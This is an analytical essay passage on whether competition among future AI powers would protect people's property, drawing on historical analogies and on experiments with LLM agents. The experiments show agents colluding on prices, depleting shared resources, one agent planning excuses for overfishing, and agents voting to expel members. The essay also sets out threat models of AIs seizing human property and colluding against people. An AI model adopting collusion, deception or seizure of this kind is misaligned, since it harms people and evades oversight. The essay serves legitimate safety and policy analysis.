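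Some AI systems might not fear becoming obsolete but still depend on others that do. In the interview, Filan imagined the most advanced systems doing 60% of the work and weaker ones doing 40%. Assadi thought that if the advanced systems seized people's property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan answered that the advanced systems could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the weaker ones could wreck the computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work.

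The threat of sabotage could deter a seizure. The permanent need for small models helps people less, because a model that expects always to be needed has less reason to worry about what happens to those who aren't.

### Rules that leave people out

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and Assadi tests it against three alternative rules. One would give property to a single AI that needed nobody else. He accepts that property rights would not protect people from such an AI, which might also arise if several AI powers merged. But his personal guess is that AI software has only a 5–10% chance of improving itself explosively, because the supply of chips would hardly grow during that time and the AI would have to generate its own data. He considers a well-coordinated group of AI systems that outgrew the rest of the economy equally dangerous.

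AI powers could instead reserve property rights for those that coordinate far better than people can. Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate well enough to do without ordinary property rules, because they would still have secrets and find it hard to bind their future selves. Two AIs might build a third to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a flaw in it. He adds that Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't take his stock. The example shows that a gap in sophistication need not lead to theft, but the seller can also call on police who are independent of Amazon.

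A rule that only AI systems may own property would be simpler. Assadi asks why AI powers would divide the world into people and AI systems when they could form coalitions that included both. He worries that denying AI systems rights would make that division more prominent, and compares this to Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804 after enslaved people had won their freedom. The possibility of mixed coalitions is a good reason to doubt that all AI systems would go to war with all people. But AI powers could take people's property without hating them, and with little fighting if people were weak enough.

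Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI powers to adopt something like this rule. They point out that humans never respected the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often ignored the property of people from other cultures. A neighbour who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't think the farmer is a thief. AI powers could similarly take from people and still trust one another. They might also be able to inspect one another's minds, in which case they wouldn't need to judge a partner's honesty by how it treated people. Assadi doubts they could do this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

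He replied that people can't trade with animals because animals don't understand offers. If ants understood wages, people might pay them to clean pipes. AI systems, by contrast, can talk to people. Filan answered that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and that people kill them anyway without worrying about the precedent. Assadi said that animals don't follow a rule against killing each other, and that most people have never considered how future AI systems might treat them. Filan noted that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. That is weak evidence, but people in this group are unusually likely to have considered that AI systems might treat humans the way humans treat animals.

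### Tasmanians and Cherokees

Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years before British settlers arrived in 1803, and by then the gap in technology was enormous. After years of killing, the colonial government moved most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

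Assadi's claim that the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate is doubtful, because in 1846 survivors petitioned Queen Victoria and described an agreement with the governor under which they had given up their country. He argues more convincingly that the Tasmanians and the British had never shared a system of property, whereas AI systems would start out inside the human one. If AI capabilities grow gradually, the two sides could have traded under one law for years before the gap between them became as large as it was in Tasmania.

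The Cherokees' history shows how badly a shared legal system can fail to protect a weaker people. They signed treaties with the United States, took up American farming methods and adopted a written constitution in 1827. The Supreme Court upheld their rights against Georgia in 1832, but the federal government forced them west in 1838.

Assadi blames the Cherokee removal on President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He considers the removal irrational because other Native nations then stopped trusting American promises, which made later wars worse. But the distrust did not spread to British investors, who lent heavily to American states during the same decade and had no reason to expect the treatment the Cherokees got. The settlers also gained land, even if the policy harmed the country as a whole.

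Other targeted rules have mainly frightened people who could imagine being subject to them. For centuries, English common law gave a husband his wife's money and goods when they married. Merchants kept investing with confidence because they did not expect to lose their own property this way. Wealthy fathers did use trusts to protect what they left to their daughters, but they were worried for their daughters rather than themselves.

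Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries and took their land. Lay landowners bought much of it. Other religious bodies had more to fear, and in 1547 the government abolished the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead.

In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of the years from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, partly because some governments worried about similar treatment. The dollar nevertheless remained the main reserve currency. AI systems may have less reason to worry when human assets are seized, because other governments might someday invade a neighbour, but an AI system can't become human.

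A rule excluding people from the protection of property law would be easy to state, and an AI power could adopt it with little fear of losing its own property. The rule would be harder to apply while human and AI property remained mixed. An AI-run bank that had lent money against a family's house would lose its collateral if another AI power took the house free of debt. AI powers would also have to decide whether a trust with human beneficiaries counted as human property, and who should receive the shares that people held in AI-run firms. These complications would protect people for a while, especially those who owned things jointly with AI powers. But AI powers could settle most of these questions in advance, for instance by requiring whoever took a house to repay the loan. They would also have a reason not to justify the seizure on the grounds that people were useless, since the same grounds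 could later be used to take property from an AI power.

### Owning property and living on it

Assadi's argument is mainly about total seizure, but a person can also lose the ability to live on what she owns while keeping legal title to all of it. Germans who had lent their savings to the government during the First World War still owned their bonds in late 1923, but inflation had made the bonds nearly worthless.

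Suppose a retired woman has savings of 100 that earn 5% a year. She needs 3 to live on in the first year, and her living costs then rise by 3% a year, perhaps because AI powers bid up the price of land and energy. Her savings last about 57 years. If AI powers also tax all wealth at 2% a year, her savings run out in the 35th year, even though nobody has confiscated anything and the tax rate is the same for everyone.

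AI powers might accept such a tax because they could earn much higher returns or spend the revenue on things they used, such as power lines and data networks. They could also write general laws that fell mainly on people, such as a charge on any land not used for computing or power generation. An AI power that owned no farms would have little reason to object, or to fear being charged next, unless it expected to want farmland itself.

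Salib and Goldstein discuss the opposite case, in which people tax AI systems that cannot vote. They expect restraint because few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property rights become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of trade. People without votes in an AI-run state would be in the same position as those companies, but they could not count on restraint if the state gained nothing from trading with them.

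Assadi expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at roughly 5–10% if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses, and they leave out most of the ways people could become poor.

Assadi's account of Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans describes a middle case between total seizure and security. Jefferson wanted the Cherokees and other nations to take up modern farming, after which they might need only about a tenth of their land. The United States would acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale, and would recognise their borders around the land they kept. Assadi thinks this plan was economically rational, though he does not call it just. An AI power could make the same calculation about how much land people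 need, and it could lower the figure whenever farming improved.

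## Agreements among rivals

AI powers would have less reason to fear that seizing people's property might set a precedent if they agreed beforehand that it would not. The hope that rivalry protects people therefore depends on its third premise, that the rivals make no agreement that leaves people out. Collusion is an agreement among rivals that benefits them at the expense of others. It can be tacit, with nobody ever proposing it, and rivals can collude on one matter while competing hard on everything else.

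### Two against one

Suppose AI firms A and B are competing for a market worth 1,000, and people own land worth 10. Either firm could stop the other from taking the land, but nobody could stop both. If the firms split the land, each gains 5 and neither falls behind in the competition for the market. Poland's neighbours similarly kept pace with one another by dividing Poland.

People can try to break up this deal by offering A 6 units to block B, keeping 4 for themselves. B would then have nothing, so it can offer to help people block A in return for 5 units, which leaves people with 5. A can then offer B 6. Any two of the three can decide what happens to the land, so someone can always make a better offer. The rules don't make people more likely to lose than A or B.

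Suppose A and B can each be certain that the other will keep a bargain, but people can't tell whether A will keep its word. A could take the 6 units from people and then split the remaining 4 with B, for a total of 8. The deal between A and B is then the only one that both parties can rely on. The third premise therefore depends largely on whether AI powers can trust one another more than people can trust any of them.

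### Why agreement might be cheap for AI

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared the costs. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs, but in a larger company more managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could build a third AI to act for both. If *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ measure how well an outcome serves each of the original AIs, the new one might maximise

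*wU*ₐ + (1 − *w*)*U*ᵦ

where the weight *w* reflects their bargaining strength. People's interests would count only if one of the original AIs already cared about them or somebody negotiated a weight for them.

He later drew two conclusions from this idea. The first was that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on those laws for protection in the way Hanson hoped. The second was that merging could disadvantage AIs under human control. An AI that people can switch off or alter would be a poor partner for one that they can't, so developers who kept that control might fall behind those who gave it up.

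Much of the advantage would come from enforcement. Suppose power A would have a 90% chance of winning a war against power B, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die and let A win on any number except ten. But if A lost the roll, it could go to war anyway, which would raise its overall chance of winning to 99%. B should therefore refuse to roll unless something can hold A to the result.

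Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest that AIs unable to read one another's minds could redesign themselves until others could see they were trustworthy. The effort might be worthwhile because it would make so many deals possible. They doubt people could take part, because if an AI offered to build a jointly trusted AI with us, we probably couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat us.

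*a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* outlines another route to cooperation but presents it as unnecessary to its case. For any situation and set of goals, some action is best, so reasoners should think more alike as they improve. Two very capable AIs might then predict each other well enough to cooperate without a contract.

Present AI systems cannot merge in this way, and future ones may find it difficult. An AI's goals may be so entangled with the rest of its neural network that nobody can separate them and combine them with another's. Punishment could also be harder than among people, because software that breaks a deal can copy itself elsewhere. The ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually, which would give people some warning. But AI powers would only need to trust one another somewhat more than people could trust them to leave people out of their agreements.

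### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than themselves. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It becomes fragile when there are many actors with different histories and opposed objectives, when they can communicate only through narrow channels, and when a single defector can ruin the plan.

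Drexler regards these conditions as design choices. A designer can have several AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them, while humans choose among the plans. If each of 20 critics would independently go along with a misleading proposal 90% of the time, all 20 would do so 12% of the time. If the critics were copies of one model, the figure could stay close to 90%.

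Drexler is right that intelligence alone does not make collusion inevitable. A common objection is that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people would be arrogant to think they could prevent it. Drexler replies that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so showing that others fail does not refute him.

His case is much weaker for institutions that people no longer control, because nobody would have a reason to set up the conditions he describes. Three AI-run firms that use similar models and publish their prices daily meet most of the conditions that make collusion easy. One honest critic can expose a lie, but a plan to divide people's land can succeed even if a small firm refuses its share, because that firm can't stop the others from taking the land.

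### When AI agents set prices

Pricing is the best-studied case of AI agents agreeing at an outsider's expense. Suppose *n* identical firms share a monopoly profit of 100 each period. A firm that undercuts the others takes all 100 once, after which everybody cuts prices and nobody makes a profit again. If firms value next period's profit at a fraction *β* of this period's, keeping prices high pays when

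*β* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

*β* must be at least 0.5 with two firms and at least 0.8 with five, so larger cartels need more patient members.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent that ran on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agents saw both firms' recent prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92.

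When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the agents charged about 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. They charged more, sometimes above 1.92, when the instructions stressed profit instead. Fish and colleagues repeated the version that stressed profit with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues replayed early rounds 3,024 times with a warning in place of the agent's own plans. The warning raised prices by 0.039 on average, whereas advice to undercut the competitor lowered them by 0.038. They also mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Strategic Collusion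 of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several commodities split the market by dividing the products between them.

High prices do not prove that anybody is enforcing an agreement. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm that cared only about current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. None of the other untrained models punished price cuts. For most of them, multiplying every amount of money by ten changed how far above the competitive level they set prices, which suggests they were following habits rather than a strategy.

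Tran and Yu also trained small models against scripted rivals. Those trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but not to punish a cut. Those trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When the researchers paired models with their own copies, some of each kind earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But only the models trained against the undercutter made a 10% cut unprofitable, and only in four of nine training runs. This is mildly good news for customers, because a newcomer willing to undercut can break a habit of high prices more easily than an enforced cartel.

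Differences between sellers can also bring prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number and type of sellers, using agents based mainly on the model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
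| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2% or 8%, depending on whether the algorithm kept learning |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results partly support Drexler. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, and it was weak between different kinds of algorithm. But three sellers charged more than two did, and a gap in capability made almost no difference, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. AI powers of unequal strength might settle into similar roles. Different instructions may not prevent collusion either, since Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level even when the two firms' agents were instructed differently.

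Whether agents keep prices high also depends on what they can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms with identical products, where competition should push prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full record of a rival's prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing occasionally, moved towards competitive prices. When the two designs competed, one agent sometimes set a high price that the other regularly undercut, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator could in principle require the less collusive design, but AI-run firms left to themselves would presumably choose the more profitable one.

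*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without any remedy, agents whose instructions stressed profit scored 0.57. Warning them that somebody was monitoring the market lowered the score to 0.24. Deducting damages for overcharging from their profits, without explaining the deduction, lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that picked random prices around the competitive level lowered it to −0.37. Garra ran each version only seven times with one model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

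The damages and the extra seller worked better than the warning because they changed what the agents could earn. Human markets rely on courts and new competitors to do the same. If AI powers controlled the courts and decided who could enter the market, people could only hope that a cartel fell apart by itself.

A cartel overcharges customers because it wants their money, and customers can respond by buying less. AI-run institutions that wanted nothing people could pay them would have no reason to overcharge, but they could still agree among themselves on who takes which land or river. The people living there would have no purchases to withhold in response.

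### Agreements that protect outsiders

Agreements can also help outsiders when competition harms them. Suppose two AI developers both skip safety tests, each hoping to release its model first. Neither gets ahead, and the public bears the extra risk. An agreement to test would protect the public without putting either developer behind the other. Treaties on shared resources can similarly stop states from ruining what they all use.

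Such an agreement can look exactly like a cartel. Firms that agree to sell less can charge more, and developers that agree to delay their best models are also agreeing to sell less. In 2026 this led to a dispute over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could discuss safety.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected public safety as a defence for restricting competition. The case shows that rivals can cite safety to justify limiting competition, which is a reason to be wary of exempting AI developers from antitrust law. But courts might also rule against developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous model, which is a good reason to want an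 exemption.

In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint programme on exhaust pollution to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete over them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. A broad antitrust exemption for cooperation on clean air could have prevented the lawsuit. An exemption for AI that covered test results but not release dates would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't allow developers to agree to slow down.

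On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement of that more ambitious kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to set limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit.

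Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*th word of a text a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, its perplexity over *N* words is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

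Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. A developer could then make its models much more capable while technically staying within the limit.

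Kaplan's objection is serious because rivals can punish only the violations they can detect. GPT-5.2 could match a competitor's price cut because it saw the new price in the next round. A developer can't see what its competitors' unreleased models can do, so it would have to rely on a measure that those competitors would have reason to manipulate.

Even with a perfect measure, someone would still have to enforce the safeguards. Each developer would want the others to respect the limit, because a rival that broke it would pull ahead. But if they all accepted weak safeguards, none would fall behind the others, and the public would bear most of the added risk. They could therefore enforce the limit strictly while letting the safeguards required to exceed it become a formality. The colonial powers at the Berlin Conference had a similar reason to enforce their rules on territorial claims and neglect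 their promise to protect Africans.

At present, governments can enforce real safeguards by fining or closing a company, and employees can warn the public when managers ignore a danger. Both checks depend on people the company can't yet replace or overrule. Independent auditors could also help if developers neither chose nor paid them. Madison opposed letting the legislature control judges' salaries for much the same reason.

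## People and resources that no rival speaks for

Rivals can harm people without colluding. Each can use a little more of something people also need, and the others may have no reason to object. The fourth premise, that some rival defends what people need to live, rules this out. The premise is easiest to test on a commons, a resource that many can use or damage and nobody owns, such as air, a river or a fish stock.

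### Why more rivals take more

Suppose *n* rivals fish the same waters. Each takes *x* units, and together they take *X*. The more they take in total, the less each unit earns, because fish become harder to find. Each rival earns

*x*(100 − *X*)

One more unit brings a rival 100 − *X* but lowers its earnings on each of its other *x* units by 1, so it stops when *x* equals 100 − *X*. When all *n* rivals do this, the total is

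*X* = 100*n*/(*n* + 1)

One user takes 50, two together take about 67 and five together take about 83. A single user bears all the harm of making fish scarcer, but when there are five, most of the harm each one causes falls on the other four.

Now suppose that people on the shore lose 60 for every unit taken, perhaps because the boats foul their drinking water. These bystanders don't fish and have no way to get compensation. The total value of the fishing to everyone, including them, is *X*(100 − *X*) − 60*X*, which is highest when *X* is 20.

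| | Total taken | Users' combined earnings | Bystanders' loss | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best total for everyone | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| One user | 50 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| Two users | 67 | 2,222 | 4,000 | −1,778 |
| Five users | 83 | 1,389 | 5,000 | −3,611 |

Even a single user takes two and a half times the best amount, because it bears none of the bystanders' losses. Competition makes things worse, so the bystanders would be better off with a monopoly than with five rivals. They would also gain if the five colluded to take 10 each. That would raise the users' earnings to 2,500 and cut the bystanders' loss to 3,000, but the users would have no reason to take less than 50 in total.

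If one of the five cares about the bystanders and stops fishing, the total falls only from 83 to 80, because the other four take more. To help much, a caring rival has to be able to restrain the others as well as itself.

### Shared treasuries and lobbies

Powerful groups can also treat a government's budget as a commons. When export prices rose temporarily in several countries, their current accounts worsened, although they could have saved the extra income. *Are Windfalls a Curse?* (Tornell and Lane, 1994) attributes this to divided control over public money. A government under unified control saves part of a windfall, but when several groups have access to the same budget, together they take more than the windfall. Lane and Tornell (1999) call this the "voracity effect" and show that it can slow growth in a country with weak legal and political institutions.

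A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose shared wealth earns a return of *α* a year, and wealth that a group has moved into private hands earns a lower return, *β*. A group leaves wealth in the pool only if the pool still earns *β* after the other groups' withdrawals. If each of *n* groups withdraws a fraction *w* of the pool each year, they settle where *α* − (*n* − 1)*w* = *β*, and their combined withdrawals are

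*nw* = *n*(*α* − *β*)/(*n* − 1)

When two groups share a pool that returns 10% a year and their private investments return 4%, each group withdraws 6% of the pool a year and the pool shrinks by 2%. If a windfall raises the pool's return to 12%, each group withdraws 8% and the pool shrinks by 4%, so a stronger economy empties the treasury faster. Rapid growth driven by AI could likewise drain a budget that people relied on for their income.

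In this model, unlike in the fishing example, adding rivals reduces the damage. With five groups and a shared return of 10%, total withdrawals are only 7.5%, so the pool grows. Lane and Tornell likewise find that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth. More rivals therefore don't always do more damage, though they do when each ignores the harm it causes the rest.

Lobbying affects outsiders in a different way. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, model a government that values both political contributions and the general welfare. Each organised group offers contributions that depend on the policy the government chooses. Let *a* be the weight the government gives to a unit of welfare, compared with a unit of contributions. Groups will pay for a policy according to what it is worth to them, so the government ends up giving their welfare a weight of 1 + *a* and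 everyone else's a weight of only *a*. A policy that brings represented groups a gain of *G* and costs unrepresented people *H* goes ahead when

(1 + *a*)*G* > *aH*

If *a* is 1, the government will accept up to 2 units of harm to outsiders for each unit that insiders gain. If *a* is 0.1, it will accept up to 11, and if *a* is 0, it will accept any amount. Rivalry between lobbies doesn't change these weights. But if everyone belonged to a represented group, everyone would have the same weight, and the government would choose as if nobody had lobbied.

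Actual governments may do much better than this suggests. Goldberg and Maggi's *Protection for Sale* tested the model on American trade barriers in 1983 and estimated that the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as contributions. At a weight of 50, a policy fails if it costs outsiders just 2% more than it earns insiders. Grossman and Helpman (2000) add in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* that, on the same estimates, most voters had an interest group representing them.

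But elections help keep *a* high. When Grossman and Helpman added voters to the model, parties gave welfare more weight as the share of well-informed voters rose. An AI-run government that didn't need votes would lose that reason to give weight to welfare, and the firms lobbying it could compete fiercely without any of them mentioning the harm to people.

### Whales

Whaling fleets killed almost 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. Norway and Britain led the hunt in the Antarctic, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the Soviet Union also sent fleets. In 1946, whaling countries signed a treaty to regulate the hunt, but for years its commission set a single Antarctic quota for all of them, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as possible before the quota ran out. The quota counted one blue whale as two fin whales or six sei whales, which did nothing to protect the most endangered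 species. By one estimate, the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to about 360 by the early 1970s.

The rivals also monitored one another poorly. Between the late 1940s and 1973, the Soviet Union killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere but reported only 2,710.

The whalers needed whales, but this didn't make them hunt sustainably. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark explained why even a sole owner might wipe out a slow-growing species. If a whale population grows by 5% a year and other investments earn 10%, the owner gets richer by killing the whales now and investing the proceeds, as long as the last ones aren't too costly to catch. By the same arithmetic, an AI power that could double its capital every year could have a financial reason to use up any forest or fish stock that grew more slowly, even if it had no rivals.

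Britain, the Netherlands and Norway gave up Antarctic whaling during the 1960s, mainly because too few whales remained for the fleets to make money. Cheap vegetable oils had also taken over much of the market for whale oil. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Many of the countries in the majority had no whaling industry to lose, and some had voters who had come to care about whales. The United States helped enforce the decision by threatening to bar Japan from fishing in American waters.

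No one spoke for whales in any whaling state while the industry was profitable. People began to defend them later, when protecting them cost little, and some populations recovered well. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic increased from about 450 to about 25,000.

Whales also benefited when people stopped wanting their oil. People might similarly be safer if AI powers wanted nothing from them, but indifferent powers could still harm them. Fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales remain, and the main threats to them are collisions with ships and entanglement in fishing gear, even though shipowners and lobster fishers have no use for whales.

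### Fallout

Between 1945 and 1980, five countries set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. On 1 March 1954, a bomb there exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests, but they continued until 1958.

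The United States and the Soviet Union both put their test sites far from the people they most needed to please. The islanders could not vote in American elections. The Soviet Union had a propaganda motive to take their side, but it was testing its own weapons upwind of villages in Kazakhstan, and the villagers could not vote their government out either.

Some of the fallout spread much further. Rain carried radioactive strontium-90 onto pastures, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk stored the strontium in their bones and teeth. Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, Missouri, collected about 320,000 baby teeth and found that children born in 1963 had roughly 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. Parents who worried about the milk could vote, and many protested.

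In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Public fear of fallout was only one reason. The Cuban missile crisis had alarmed both superpowers the year before, they hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. They also gave up little by signing, because they could keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

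The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 5% of the natural background and then declined. France and China, which hadn't signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. France did so in Polynesia, far from most French voters.

Villagers in Kazakhstan benefited from the treaty though they had no say in it. Global fallout mixed so thoroughly in the atmosphere that the superpowers couldn't protect children in Missouri or Moscow without also protecting children elsewhere. This is incidental protection at its best, and it depended on the powerful and the powerless breathing the same air. The superpowers dealt much better with harm they shared than with harm they could put somewhere remote.

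### Commons that users have managed well

Many groups have shared a resource without ruining it, even with no monopoly or outside ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that had lasted for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let residents send only as many cows to the common mountain pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check whether someone was following it.

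In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tend to share. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) summarises the first six. The resource and its users have clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and the people affected by the rules help make them. Someone monitors the resource and its users, penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence, and the group has an accessible way to settle disputes. The seventh condition, according to *From Firms to Computation* (2025), is that outside authorities respect the users' right to govern themselves. The eighth, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, applies to commons within larger systems, where users organise the rules in several layers.

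A few AI powers with good sensors might meet most of these conditions more easily than a village could, but the conditions explain how users preserve a resource for themselves. In 1483 Törbel barred outsiders who bought land there from using the common pasture. AI powers could likewise manage a river well for cooling and power generation while giving people downstream no right to its water. One of the conditions is that those affected help make the rules. That condition would protect people downstream only if the AI powers counted them as affected and let them take part.

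### AI agents sharing a resource

Experiments with language models test whether AI agents can manage a commons. The best-known early one is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024). In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can safely catch 10 tons each from a full lake, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

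Most of the 15 models soon destroyed the resource. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar settings. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined four established agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

Newer work has found much better results in small groups of equals. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four copies of a model share a pool of money that doubles after each round. Besides the version for equals, there is one with a "boss", who sees the others' choices before taking money, and one with a "king", who can also take everything that is left. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs of each version:

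| Model | Equals | One boss | One king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The equals had only a weak incentive to take more, since taking another $3 earned an agent 1 point but reduced its share of what remained by 0.75 points. The results for the king are more worrying, because AI powers are unlikely to be exactly equal, and one that is upstream or moves last can do more damage than the others.

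Group size matters as well. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write cooperative and selfish strategies for sharing a resource. The researchers then simulated users who tended to copy whichever kind earned more. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% is the best, groups of 4 ended at 91% and groups of 64 at 15%. The agents were anonymous and couldn't negotiate, much like the rivals in the fishing example, and the results are consistent with that example.

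A single bad participant can ruin a commons. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent trained to be antisocial joined four that could sustain a fishery by themselves. None of these five-agent groups lasted 12 months. In one run, the antisocial agent planned its excuses before it made its catch.

Scarcity also causes failures among agents that manage well when there is plenty. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. The agents could not communicate. They preserved the reserve while their combined needs stayed within its fastest rate of renewal, but ran it down when needs exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%, reducing their own later supply. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have kept the reserve going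 if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write laws for a fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the proportion of communities that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, the proportion rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Adding a shared treasury of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly because the agents distributed the savings instead of expelling members.

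The votes on expulsion are the most relevant to people. Rehm repeatedly had the agents vote on versions of one law. It passed in 8% of votes when a preview named the member it would expel immediately, and in 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. In seven of eight models, agents were also more willing to support their own bill when it removed another agent than when it removed them. AI powers might similarly reject a law that openly sacrificed people but accept a general rule on land or water that had the same effect years later.

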